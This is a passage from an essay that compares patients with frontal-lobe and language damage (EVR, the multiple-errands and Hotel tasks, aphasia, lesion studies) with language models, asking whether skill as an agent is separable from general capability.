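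Like the distributed view, Duncan's theory implies that agency and other abilities should improve together, but the two views have different implications for what to train. If a model gets better at short, unfamiliar puzzles without any practice at acting, it should also become a better agent on Duncan's view, but it might not on the distributed view, because its parts would not have learned to work together over a long task.

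Improvement from broad training can look sudden. In the dinner example, a system with 70 units of the shared resource can describe a dinner but not organise one. Training that raises it to 85 units would not change the descriptions, which were already perfect, but the system would start to organise dinners successfully. Someone watching only those two tasks would think that agency had suddenly appeared, but also testing tasks that need 72, 75 and 78 units would have shown steady progress.

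A real jump is possible too. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that a badly designed scaffold can hide what a model can do, so that a seemingly minor repair produces a large gain. That would be an agency overhang, although its size would depend on how bad the scaffold had been. A successful redesign could also bring rapid progress, and the distributed view doesn't indicate when someone might find one.

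The view is difficult to refute because its supporters can describe almost any result as an interaction between parts. But they would find it hard to explain a simple scaffold that let an unchanged model complete far longer tasks than it could with an already good scaffold. They would also find it hard to explain why removing a small part of a trained network made the model give up early but affected nothing else it did.

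## Patients who keep their knowledge but cannot organise their lives

The closest human equivalent would be someone who loses a small part of the brain and can no longer manage everyday life, but is otherwise unchanged. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man they called EVR, who seemed to be such a case.

### A man who could not decide

EVR was an accountant with a wife, children and a reputation for prudence. When he was 35, surgeons removed a tumour that was pressing on his frontal lobes. He was left with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which includes the lower part of the medial region and the inner part of the orbital region. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) report in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that he then became too unreliable and disorganised to keep a job. He started an unwise business and went bankrupt. His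 long marriage ended, he soon began and ended a relationship with a disreputable partner, and he eventually had to move in with his parents.

He also struggled with small decisions. Choosing a restaurant could take hours, because he compared the menus, seating and atmosphere, and drove to each one to see how busy it was. Even then he might not be able to choose.

Yet he did well, sometimes outstandingly, on almost every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and executive function. His scores were so good that some assessors thought he was faking his problems. Damasio's group later asked him how he would handle awkward social situations. He thought of plenty of options and could predict where each would lead, but then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

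EVR still had the drive to act, since he started a business and a relationship, but he seems to have lost the ability to weigh one option against another. Damasio's colleagues designed a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task, to measure this ability. Players choose cards from four decks, and each card wins or loses money. Two decks lose money in the long run, but the wins and losses are too hard to tally exactly. Healthy players gradually learn to avoid the bad decks, and they start to sweat very slightly before choosing from one. Patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the bad decks and don't sweat in this way beforehand.

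Damasio took this to mean that emotional reactions normally steer people away from options that have hurt them before. Schneider and Koenigs think the exact mechanism is still unclear, partly because damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex can also make people worse at the game. But other experiments also suggest that patients with ventromedial damage have trouble weighing options. They are more likely than healthy people to prefer X to Y and Y to Z, but Z to X. In another experiment, they kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it.

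This makes EVR a less direct model of an AI agent than he first appears, because a user normally gives an agent its goal, and much of EVR's trouble was in choosing one. However, any long task involves many small choices between reasonable options, and patients with this kind of damage do badly at those too. When researchers had such patients look for an apartment, the patients took longer than healthy people and found fewer workable solutions.

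### Errands in a London street

*Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* points out that standard tests rarely let people organise their own behaviour for more than a few minutes or manage competing tasks. Shallice and the psychologist Paul Burgess devised two tests that did. *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991) describes how three people with prefrontal injuries from accidents did on them. All three had high IQs and did well on tests of perception and language. Two of them also did well on various other tests of frontal lobe function.

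The six-element test took place at a desk. The patients had 15 minutes to work on six simple tasks, which was not enough time to finish them all. The tasks came in three pairs: dictating descriptions of two routes, solving two sets of arithmetic problems and writing down the names of two sets of pictures. The patients could switch tasks whenever they liked, but could not do both tasks of a pair in a row. The first items in each task earned more points than the later ones, so the best strategy was to spend about two and a half minutes on each task. The patients got no cue to switch, and they typically spent far too long on one task.

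For the multiple-errands test, Shallice and Burgess took the patients to a London shopping street with a list of errands. The patients had to buy a few cheap items, such as a brown loaf and a packet of pastilles, be at a certain place at a certain time, and send a postcard with several facts on it, including which place in Britain had been coldest the day before. The rules were to spend as little as possible, stay within a marked area, and not enter a shop without buying something. The patients could do the errands in any order, so a sensible person would read the whole list first and notice, for example, that a newspaper would give the temperatures.

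The patients made many more mistakes than healthy people. One did not buy soap because the shop was out of a favourite brand, although any soap would have done. Another left the permitted area to look for something that was on sale inside it. A shopkeeper went after a patient who had walked out with a newspaper without paying. None of these mistakes came from not knowing how shops work.

Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They concluded that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it back to mind later unless something in front of them prompted it. In the six-element test, patients with half-finished arithmetic on the desk had a constant reminder to continue but none to stop.

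Morris, Kotitsa and colleagues, in *Virtual reality investigation of strategy formation, rule breaking and prospective memory*, later tested this kind of memory in 35 people who had had surgery on their frontal lobes. The participants moved through a computer-generated bungalow, choosing furniture for removal. They also had to shut the front door after coming in, label anything made of glass "fragile", and return to the front door every five minutes to look for a van. The patients were as good as healthy people at shutting the door, slightly worse at labelling the glass and much worse at checking for the van. On average, they checked about a minute late, compared with 14 seconds late for the healthy group.

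The patients therefore had the most trouble when they had the least to remind them, as Shallice and Burgess would expect. Only about half of the healthy group remembered to shut the front door, so this was not simply an easier task. But each person had only one chance to shut it, so a small deficit in the patients could have gone unnoticed.

If a single supervisor does all the controlling, it is hard to explain why two of the patients passed the usual frontal tests. Burgess (2000), in *Strategy application disorder*, notes that other patients also show striking differences between their performance on such open-ended tests and on card sorting or naming words. He takes this as evidence that executive function has separable parts. The several-functions view fits these results most easily. It also best fits the contrast between EVR, who agonised over each choice, and the 1991 patients, who plunged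 into one task and forgot the others.

### How far to trust the cases

Shallice and Burgess studied these three people because the gap between their test scores and their daily lives was so large. The gap is smaller in the typical patient. In *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Tranel describes giving both tests to nine people with ventromedial damage, 25 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 20 healthy people. This time the errands were in an American shopping mall, and observers counted rule breaks, inefficiencies, misunderstandings and uncompleted tasks.

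| Group | Average number of errors on the errands test |
|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal damage | 7.6 |
| Other prefrontal damage | 5.9 |
| Damage outside the prefrontal cortex | 4.5 |
| No brain damage | 3.4 |

The ventromedial patients did clearly worse than the healthy group, and their IQs and card-sorting scores were no different from the other patients'. But even healthy people made several mistakes, and Tranel concludes that the test would not be much use for diagnosing an individual. On the six-element test, the differences between the groups could have been due to chance.

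It is also hard to tell exactly which parts of these patients' brains were damaged. Traffic accidents tend to cause damage in several places, and Tranel points out that the 1991 paper gives too little detail to show whether the injuries reached the ventromedial region. Infections can also damage several places. *Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage*, by Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues, describes a woman who did almost nothing on her own initiative except eat and play games. A brain infection had destroyed much of her prefrontal cortex on both sides, but it had also damaged her temporal lobes, so her behaviour cannot show what frontal damage does by itself.

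A more serious problem is that normal test scores may hide a loss of fluid intelligence. As Duncan argued, Wechsler IQ can stay high after such a loss, and Shallice and Burgess used the Wechsler scale. *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test* reports that neurological patients did worse than healthy people even after the researchers allowed for differences in IQ. But they too used the Wechsler scale, so their result does not answer Duncan's objection.

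The card-sorting test provides a better answer. According to *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022), lost fluid intelligence largely explains why patients fail card sorting and similar tests, but not why they fail more lifelike ones, such as a simulated hotel job. If EVR had lost a lot of fluid intelligence, he should therefore have done badly on the standard executive tests. He did not, and neither did two of the three patients from 1991.

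This is only indirect evidence, because a very intelligent person could lose some fluid intelligence and still have enough to sort cards, and nobody had measured these patients' fluid intelligence before they were injured. The strongest evidence against Duncan's theory would be a patient who cannot organise a day despite undiminished fluid intelligence, and these patients come close to providing it.

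### People who lose language but can still think

EVR and the 1991 patients show only a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require people who have lost knowledge but can still organise their lives. The best-known candidates have aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke in the left half of the brain.

In 2000 the neuropsychologist Rosemary Varley and a colleague described a man who could hardly understand or produce a sentence, but could still work out causes and effects and recognise that another person held a false belief. In 2005 her group tested three men who could not reliably tell from the order of words who had done what to whom. The men could still use structure in arithmetic, because they could do subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered and follow the brackets in a sum.

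The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues reached a similar conclusion from brain scans of healthy people. Areas that respond strongly to sentences respond very little to arithmetic or logic puzzles, which activate the multiple-demand network instead. Other patients with severe aphasia play chess or compose music. Chess is especially relevant because players must plan several moves ahead and change the plan when the opponent does something unexpected.

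Other researchers disagree. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* reviews work by Juliana Baldo and colleagues, who gave stroke patients the card-sorting test and a set of visual puzzles. Patients with worse language also tended to do worse on both. In a later study, people with aphasia had more difficulty with puzzles that required reasoning about relationships than with those they could solve by matching a pattern. Baldo suggests that people normally use silent speech to help them reason.

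According to *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, the disagreement is largely about who counts as severely aphasic. Most of the people in the famous cases had lost grammar but could still match single words to pictures. Similar patients also did fairly well on Baldo's tests. Those who reasoned poorly had lost much more, including the meanings of many words.

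This explanation is reasonable, but there is another. Language and reasoning depend on neighbouring parts of the brain, and a stroke large enough to destroy language is likely to damage both. A correlation across stroke patients therefore cannot show that losing language caused the poor reasoning. But a few people who reason well without grammar are enough to show that reasoning does not require it, however many others without grammar reason poorly.

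Even so, aphasia is not quite the reverse of EVR's condition. Chess and arithmetic have fixed rules and a clear goal, which makes them more like the tests EVR passed than the life he could not manage. The reverse would be someone who failed tests of language or knowledge but organised the errands well. Many people with aphasia do run their own lives, but that is an everyday observation rather than a measured comparison.

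Aphasia also removes language, which is not the same as knowledge. Semantic dementia, which gradually destroys people's knowledge of what words and objects mean, is a closer match for the reverse case, where knowledge is lost but competent action remains. Early on, many patients can still solve visual puzzles and keep to their daily routines, but later they start to misuse objects they no longer recognise. Competent action seems to survive the loss of knowledge less well than knowledge survives the loss of competent action. This is not surprising, since many everyday tasks depend on knowing what objects are for. It is hard to make tea, for example, without knowing what a kettle does.

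### What aphasia suggested about language models

Separating language from thought became a popular way to explain the language models of 2022 and 2023. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum (2023; journal version 2024) distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, while functional competence is using the language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, knowledge of the situation and an understanding of other people. A model could write "the trophy doesn't fit in the case because it is too big" grammatically and still be wrong about which object is too big.

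Mahowald and colleagues argued that models had come close to mastering formal competence but were still inconsistent at functional competence, which often required special training or outside software. Since the brain uses different systems for the two, they suggested that a model might also need separate systems, which developers could build in or which could emerge during training.

People often mention the comparison with aphasia alongside the frontal lobe comparison, but only the frontal lobe comparison implies an agency overhang. If a model is like EVR, it can already think well and lacks only the ability to act on its thoughts. If it is the reverse of a person with aphasia, it speaks fluently but cannot think well. Its fluency then makes it seem more capable than it is, and adding a planner would improve it very little.

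Models have since become far better at reasoning, mostly through further training of the same kind of network. Describing them as language without thought is therefore out of date, but language and thought could still be separate inside a model. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) tests this in five models by finding, for each of ten tasks, the small part of the network that accounts for most of the model's performance. The parts for grammar tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks. They also overlapped little with one another, so the models did not seem to have a single language system like the brain's. The researchers found some sign of a division when they tested how well the part for one task could perform another. This evidence favours many partly separate mechanisms over two large ones, and suggests that a model can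 acquire functional abilities without anyone building a separate system for them.

Others questioned what the brain evidence implied. *Large Language Models* (2023) treats the distinction between formal and functional competence as useful whether or not it matches the brain. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) makes the more important objection that language and thought may not have developed separately, even if they use different mechanisms in adults. Language can shape how a child learns to think, and an adult who later loses language keeps the abilities it helped to build.

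The same objection applies to EVR, who had 35 years of working frontal lobes before his operation.

### Damage in infancy

To find out whether knowledge can develop without normal frontal lobes, researchers need to study people who have lacked them since early childhood. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described two. One was a 20-year-old woman who had been run over by a vehicle when she was 15 months old. The other was a 23-year-old man. Surgeons had removed a tumour from his right frontal lobe when he was three months old. Both patients had seemed to recover well. They grew up in stable homes with college-educated parents, and their siblings behaved normally.

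The woman's teachers thought she was intelligent, but she routinely failed to finish her work. By 14 she was so disruptive that she had to live in a treatment centre. She stole, lied, ran away and could not keep any job others found for her. The man got through high school with some difficulty and became much worse once he no longer had its routines. He spent his days watching television and listening to music, ran up large debts and was too unreliable to keep a job. Neither made realistic plans for the future, and both depended on their parents for money and supervision.

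Like EVR, both patients scored normally on tests of general knowledge, language, memory and mental arithmetic. The woman scored higher in reading than 86 percent of people her age, and the man higher than 63 percent. But they scored at the very bottom of the range on most attempts at the Tower of Hanoi, a planning puzzle with discs and rods. In the gambling game they kept choosing the bad decks, as patients injured as adults do.

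They knew less than EVR about how to behave. They could think of far fewer ways to deal with a social problem than he could, and they often missed what the problem was. When the researchers gave them moral dilemmas, they reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, which is typical of a 10-year-old. Their conduct was also worse. Anderson and colleagues had studied more than 25 people with similar damage acquired in adulthood, and few of them stole or attacked anyone.

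Anderson and colleagues suggest that the damage interfered with learning from reward and punishment. Most children find that lying makes people angry, and the unpleasant experience helps them learn not to do it. The woman's parents noticed when she was three that she hardly reacted to punishment, and a child like that may never learn this lesson. The brain did not compensate for this damage as it sometimes does for other early injuries. Some children who lose the entire left half of the cortex at a similar age grow up with language problems that seem milder than these two people's social problems.

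Two people are very few to base a theory on, and their injuries differed, since the woman's affected both sides of the brain and the man's only the right. Anderson and colleagues knew of just two comparable earlier cases, neither with a precise record of the damage. The moral reasoning tests also have a weakness, because people who have spent years in trouble with parents, teachers and the police might think mostly about punishment even without brain damage.

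If the findings are right, they only partly support the idea that knowledge can come first and control later. Both people learned to read, calculate and remember facts about as well as anyone else, so a good deal of knowledge can develop without normal frontal lobes. Each still had at least one working dorsolateral region, however, so they had not lost all control. They did not develop the knowledge most closely tied to conduct, which people seem to acquire partly by acting and experiencing the consequences. Giving such a person control at 20 would presumably not be enough, because they would still have to learn much of what control normally draws on. Nobody has been able to test this, since neither therapy nor medication helped the woman and no treatment can replace the missing tissue.

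Unlike these two people, a language model can learn social and moral rules from text without being punished, and it can probably discuss a moral dilemma better than either of them could. The comparison is more worrying for knowledge that text seldom contains, such as which of one's own mistakes are likely to recur. If a model can learn these things only by acting, it will still lack some of the knowledge it needs when developers add a planner to the finished model.

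## What studies of groups of patients show about planning and intelligence

EVR and the 1991 patients were unusual cases. Researchers test many patients to find out whether people who plan badly after a brain injury have usually lost more than fluid intelligence. They compare the patients' planning with that of healthy people who have the same fluid intelligence. Duncan has worked on several of these studies, including some whose results do not fit his theory.

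### Allowing for fluid intelligence

Roca, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, tested 44 people with frontal damage and 33 healthy people of similar age and reading ability. On average, the patients scored 91 on the Culture Fair intelligence test, against 104 for the healthy group. They made 12.9 errors in card sorting, against 8.0. In a three-minute verbal fluency test, they named 34 words beginning with F, A or S, against 42.

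The researchers then used a standard statistical adjustment to see how much of each deficit lost fluid intelligence could explain. It amounts to fitting the equation

score = *a* + *b* × IQ + *c* × patient,

where "patient" is 1 for a patient and 0 for a healthy person. The number *b* is the change in score that goes with each point of Culture Fair IQ, and *c* is the gap that remains between a patient and a healthy person with the same IQ. If *c* is close to zero, lost fluid intelligence can account for the whole deficit.

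For both tests, the remaining gap could have been due to chance, and Roca and colleagues concluded that fluid intelligence entirely explained the deficits. A rough calculation from their averages and correlations suggests that this conclusion is more convincing for card sorting. The 13-point gap in IQ would account for about 4.3 of the patients' 4.9 extra errors, but for only about five of the eight words by which they fell short.

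Later they gave more tests to 21 of the patients and to 25 other healthy people. One test was the Hotel task, a more realistic version of the six-element test that the 1991 patients had failed. Participants have 15 minutes to try five jobs, such as sorting coins for a charity collection and looking up telephone numbers. The experimenter tells them that they cannot finish and should do some of each. They can check the time only by uncovering a clock. The ideal is three minutes per job, and the score is the total number of seconds above or below that across the five jobs. Someone who spent all 15 minutes on one job would score 1,440.

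The patients scored 585 seconds and the healthy group 319. This time fluid intelligence explained little of the difference, because its correlation with performance was only 0.25. If the gap in IQ was the same as in the larger group, it accounts for roughly 50 of the 266 additional seconds. After adjusting for fluid intelligence, the study still found clear deficits on this task, in explaining proverbs, in noticing tactless remarks in a story and in two tests of holding back an obvious response. The deficit on the Iowa Gambling Task was no longer clear, but only three of the 21 patients had damage mainly in the lower medial region, where EVR's damage was.

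The same division appears in people without focal brain damage. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* (Roca, Manes and colleagues, 2014) compared 15 people with schizophrenia with 14 healthy people. After adjustment for fluid intelligence, the patients no longer showed deficits in card sorting and verbal fluency, but they still did in the Hotel task, which had a correlation of 0.05 with fluid intelligence. The group's earlier studies of Parkinson's disease and frontotemporal dementia had given similar results. None of these conditions is confined to one part of the brain, so the results show that the division is common but not which part of the brain it comes from.

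The 2010 study also tested the idea that fluid intelligence is merely an average of several separate functions. If so, a patient who has lost one function but still scores 100 on the Culture Fair must be unusually good at the others. Compared with healthy people who score 100, such patients should do worse on tests of the lost function and better on tests of the others. Roca and colleagues found no such pattern. They acknowledge that the effect would be hard to detect if fluid intelligence combines many functions, or if existing tests do not separate them.

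Finally, they looked at what remained of five deficits after the adjustment. Patients who did worse than expected on one test tended slightly to do worse than expected on the others, and the overall shortfall was larger in patients with more damage at the front of the right frontal lobe (a correlation of 0.59). *The role of Area 10 (BA10) in human multitasking* links poor multitasking to the outer right side of area 10, in the frontopolar region. These results made the region a plausible location for an ability, separate from fluid intelligence, to organise one's time.

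### Which damage lowers fluid intelligence

Duncan's theory also predicts that damage to the multiple-demand network will lower fluid intelligence, but damage to the language areas beside it will not. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018) tested this in 80 patients in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*. The network's exact position varies between people, so they mapped it using scans of 63 healthy volunteers doing easy and hard memory tasks. For each voxel, they calculated the proportion of volunteers in whom it responded more to the hard task. They measured a patient's damage to the network by adding up these proportions for every voxel in the lesion, so tissue counted for more if it belonged to the network in more people. They made a similar map of the language areas from scans of 220 people reading.

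The researchers estimated each patient's fluid intelligence before the injury from age and a reading test, then compared it with the patient's current scores. More damage to the network went with a larger loss (a correlation of 0.30), but more damage to the language areas did not (0.04). After allowing for fluid intelligence, they found that verbal fluency was worse in patients with more damage to the language areas, but not in those with more damage to the network.

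This is good evidence that the location of damage matters, but a correlation of 0.30 means that damage to the network accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in lost fluid intelligence. Some of the remaining variation must come from errors in estimating what people could do before they were injured.

Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) studied a larger sample and came to a different conclusion in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*. They gave 227 patients and 165 healthy people 12 puzzles from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker chooses the missing piece of a pattern. Each patient had damage on only one side of the brain, usually from a tumour or stroke.

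| Group | Average number of puzzles solved (out of 12) |
|---|---|
| Healthy people | 8.7 |
| Damage outside the frontal lobes | 8.1 |
| Left frontal damage | 7.7 |
| Right frontal damage | 6.5 |

Only the frontal groups did reliably worse than healthy people. This partly counters the 2008 study's finding of no special frontal deficit in Matrix Reasoning, although the two studies used different puzzles. But patients with damage to the multiple-demand network did no worse than patients without such damage, and the extent of the damage did not predict their scores either.

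This negative result deserves less weight for two reasons. First, 153 of the 176 patients with usable scans had some damage to the network, which left only 23 for comparison. Second, Cipolotti and colleagues defined the extent of damage as the share of the lesion that lay in the network. On this measure, a 2-millilitre lesion entirely inside the network scores 100 percent, while a 40-millilitre lesion that destroys 10 millilitres of the network scores only 25 percent, though it does five times as much damage there. Woolgar and colleagues measured the amount of the network destroyed, which is what Duncan's theory is about.

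A failed replication is harder to dismiss. In an earlier analysis of the same 80 patients, Woolgar's group found a correlation of 0.65 between damage to the network and loss of fluid intelligence among patients with parietal damage, but only nine patients had such damage. Cipolotti and colleagues studied a larger parietal group and found almost no correlation (0.06). They note that this does not prove the network is unimportant.

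To find which areas mattered, the researchers had to account for lesions often damaging neighbouring areas together. They treated the brain as a graph, with small blocks of tissue as points joined by lines. Each line carried two numbers. One was how often lesions included both blocks, and the other reflected how badly patients with such lesions did on the puzzles. The researchers then used a statistical model to find clusters in each set of numbers separately. Poor scores clustered mainly in the right middle and inferior frontal gyri, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, with a weak contribution from the right parietal lobe.

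The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. When Cipolotti and colleagues examined the parts of the multiple-demand network one at a time, they found that damage to a right frontal part did predict lower scores. Perhaps the network matters for fluid intelligence, but some parts matter much more than others.

The choice of test also affects which brain areas are linked to intelligence. In *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function*, Barbey, Colom and colleagues (2012) tested 182 patients on the Wechsler scale, which includes vocabulary, and linked general intelligence to frontal and parietal areas mainly on the left. Even within Raven's puzzles, patients with right frontal damage had particular trouble when a pattern changed step by step across the grid, and less when they had to add or subtract shapes. Researchers who adjust for fluid intelligence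 are therefore adjusting only for what their chosen test measures.

### Fluency and the Stroop task

Chan, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, disagree with the 2010 study about verbal fluency. Their 39 frontal patients produced an average of 31 words, while 46 healthy people produced 50. Fewer people took the Stroop task, in which the patients needed 154 seconds to name the ink colours of 112 words and the healthy people needed 125. Both deficits remained after the researchers allowed for scores on Raven's puzzles.

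The comparison between patients with left and right frontal damage is more informative. The two groups did about equally well on Raven's puzzles, which measure fluid intelligence, but patients with left frontal damage produced 27 words, compared with 38 for those with right frontal damage, and took 180 seconds on the Stroop task, compared with 114. Fluid intelligence is therefore unlikely to explain these differences.

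Damage to language areas might explain part of it, since both tasks require people to find words quickly. This would fit Woolgar and colleagues' result for fluency. It could also explain why the 2010 study found a smaller deficit, because only two of its patients with left lateral damage had lost more than a tenth of Brodmann area 44, an important language area. But language problems probably don't explain all of it. Chan and colleagues found no clear difference between the left and right groups in naming pictures, and *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* reports that fluid intelligence does not fully explain fluency even when people have to invent designs rather than words. Some frontal deficits therefore seem more specific than Duncan's theory suggests, although producing words for a minute is a much simpler task than organising a day.

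### Three lifelike tasks

Smith, Duncan and colleagues asked whether the deficits that fluid intelligence does not explain have a common source. They tested 32 patients and 30 healthy people of similar age and education. The patients had damage in many parts of the cortex, mostly from tumours and strokes, and only 14 had purely frontal damage.

The first task was a shorter version of the Hotel task, in which participants had nine minutes to divide among three sorting jobs. In the second, participants read 12 short stories about everyday situations. After each story, they answered one question about social judgement, one about emotion and one about what to do. Each question had a right answer, a plausible but worse one and a very wrong one.

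The third task tested whether patients fail the Hotel task because they become so absorbed in one job that they forget the others. A picture and an incomplete word appeared together on a screen. Depending on a small cue, participants judged either whether the pictured object would fit in a shoebox or whether adding the letter "a" would complete the word. The cue changed after 4, 6 or 12 trials. If absorption was the problem, patients should find it harder to switch after 12 trials than after 4.

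| Measure | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel task: seconds away from an equal division of time | 335 | 158 |
| Stories: wrong answers | 17% | 12% |
| Stories: seconds per correct answer | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| Switching: additional seconds needed after 12 trials rather than 4 | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The patients' average Culture Fair IQ was 96, against 107 for the healthy group. All four deficits remained statistically significant after allowing for this difference. In the Hotel task, the IQ difference accounts for only about 42 of the 177 additional seconds, by the same rough calculation as before.

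The researchers then measured the damage to two networks, the multiple-demand network and the default mode network. The default mode network is a set of regions that are often more active when people rest, let their minds wander or imagine a scene than when they concentrate on a task. Some researchers think it keeps track of the wider situation, which might help someone remember that they have other jobs to do.

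Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lower fluid intelligence, with a correlation of 0.53. This supports the finding of Woolgar and colleagues. The relationship was weaker but still held when Smith and colleagues left out nine patients who had also been in the earlier sample. But damage to the multiple-demand network did not significantly predict performance on the lifelike tasks, and neither did damage to the default mode network, for which the correlations were all close to zero.

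The six patients with the worst scores after adjustment for fluid intelligence had damage in quite different places. Even among patients with only frontal damage, the four who did worst did not share damage at the front of the lobe, so the link Roca and colleagues found did not reappear.

The three deficits were also only weakly related to one another. Patients who were slow to answer questions about the stories tended to be slow to switch after a long run (0.43), but no other correlation between measures was significant. The correlation between the Hotel task and the additional delay in switching was −0.01, which suggests that absorption in one job was not the main reason patients failed the Hotel task. If it were, the patients who had most trouble breaking off should have divided their time worst.

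### Many ways to fail

Smith and colleagues conclude that lifelike tasks may need no special ability beyond those that simpler tasks need. A lifelike task combines many processes that affect each other, including reading, remembering, judging time and choosing. Damage to any of them can spoil the result, so different patients may fail for different reasons.

Lifelike tasks could be very sensitive to brain damage but only weakly correlated with each other if each one depends on many components. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a task needs ten components and an injury has an independent 10 percent chance of disabling each one. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, compared with 10 percent for a task that needs only one component. If two ten-component tasks shared two of their components, the correlation between failing one and failing the other would be only about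 0.13.

The sample is too small to establish this. With 32 patients, a correlation has to be at least about 0.35 to reach significance. The correlation of 0.31 between the Hotel task and slow answers to the stories is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one of about 0.6. Damage to the multiple-demand network also correlated with worse performance on the Hotel task and the stories, at 0.23 to 0.28. Duncan's theory predicts correlations in this direction, and a larger study might show that they are real.

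The tasks were probably also noisy. The switching score came from eight switches after four trials and eight after 12. In the stories, the difference in errors was about two questions out of 36. Noise weakens correlations between tasks, so it could hide a shared cause. Averaging two attempts at the Hotel task should have reduced its noise, but its correlations with the other tasks remained low.

However, noise in the lifelike tasks cannot explain why the deficits remained after the adjustment, because it does not systematically make patients look worse than healthy people with the same IQ. Noise in the Culture Fair could explain it, since adjusting for a poor measure of fluid intelligence removes too little of its influence. According to Roca and colleagues, the test has a correlation of 0.81 with general intelligence, so about two-thirds of the variation in its scores reflects general intelligence.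 Correcting for this raises the part of the Hotel deficit that fluid intelligence explains from about 42 seconds to about 64, which still leaves more than 110 seconds unexplained.

A third possibility is that the lifelike tasks depend on several distinct control functions, such as starting, monitoring and remembering an intention. Under this explanation, the same few functions recur from task to task, whereas Smith and colleagues' explanation allows almost any mental process to be the cause. Their results do not favour either explanation. A person can fail the Hotel task by forgetting the other jobs, misjudging the time or working too slowly, and a single score cannot distinguish these failures. Smith and colleagues tried to isolate one function with the switching task, but their patients were slow even when they did not have to switch (2.4 seconds per trial, against 1.6). Some of the extra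 delay after 12 trials may therefore reflect general slowness.

Total lesion size did not predict performance on any of the lifelike tasks. This fits the "many ways to fail" explanation poorly, because larger lesions should disable more components. The sample may have been too small to show an effect of lesion size, or some of the deficit may have had little to do with the lesion. People who have had a stroke or tumour may be tired, anxious or on medication, and the session lasted up to two hours. Four patients were too tired to do the switching task. Comparing the patients with people who had been seriously ill but had no brain damage would help to rule out these other causes.

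### Consequences for the four views

The card-sorting results support Duncan's view, as do the two studies that link fluid intelligence to damage in the multiple-demand network. The Hotel task results count against it, because patients do much worse on that task than their fluid intelligence predicts. His theory can still explain how people solve new problems, but it seems to explain only partly why some patients cannot organise their time.

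A separate supervisor could explain why lost fluid intelligence doesn't fully account for the Hotel deficit. But if one supervisor managed all three of Smith and colleagues' tasks, patients who failed one should usually have failed the others, and damage in a particular place should have predicted failure. The best candidate for that place was the front of the right frontal lobe, until the newer study failed to confirm it. These results come from too few patients to rule out a supervisor, but the group studies support this view the least.

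Chan and colleagues found differences between left and right frontal damage, and the lifelike tasks correlated only weakly with one another. Both findings support the view that there are several separate functions. The scattered lesions fit the distributed view at least as well, but that view has difficulty explaining why some locations clearly matter more than others, at least for fluid intelligence. In Cipolotti and colleagues' study, patients with right frontal damage solved fewer puzzles than those with left frontal damage, although their lesions were of similar size.

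None of these studies found an area whose loss reliably takes away only the ability to organise a task. The single cases suggest that agency may sometimes be lost on its own, but in the typical patient it seems to fail along with other abilities, and for more than one reason.

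## Whether skill as an agent is separate from general capability in language models

Patients with frontal damage do worse on the Hotel task than their fluid intelligence predicts. Researchers can look for a similar shortfall in language models by checking whether models that answer short questions well also carry out tasks as well as expected. If agency is just general problem-solving, as Duncan thinks it is in people, a model's score on short, unfamiliar problems should predict most of its performance as an agent. If agency is separate, some models should be much better at short problems than at acting as agents, or the reverse.

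### One large component and a small one

The research organisation Epoch AI compared how models rank on different benchmarks. The median correlation between rankings on two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* takes this further with principal component analysis. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores, called the first component, that captures as much of the variance between models as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the rest as possible, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance. All its main weights were positive, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing bugs in real software. So at least some skill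 as an agent rises and falls with performance on other benchmarks.

The second component was only borderline larger than random data would produce. Its highest weights were on tests in which agents do office work, operate a computer or build factories in the video game Factorio, and it had negative weights on tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were from OpenAI. Greg Burnham, who did the analysis, called the component "Claudiness".

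Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, there are many abilities that each take separate work, but customers want all of them, so developers pay for that work. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agents that write code and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths.

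The deep world is close to Duncan's theory, while the contingent world would fit the view that agency is several functions. An agency overhang could exist in a contingent world because developers might neglect agency for years, but they would have to train models for agency to close the overhang.

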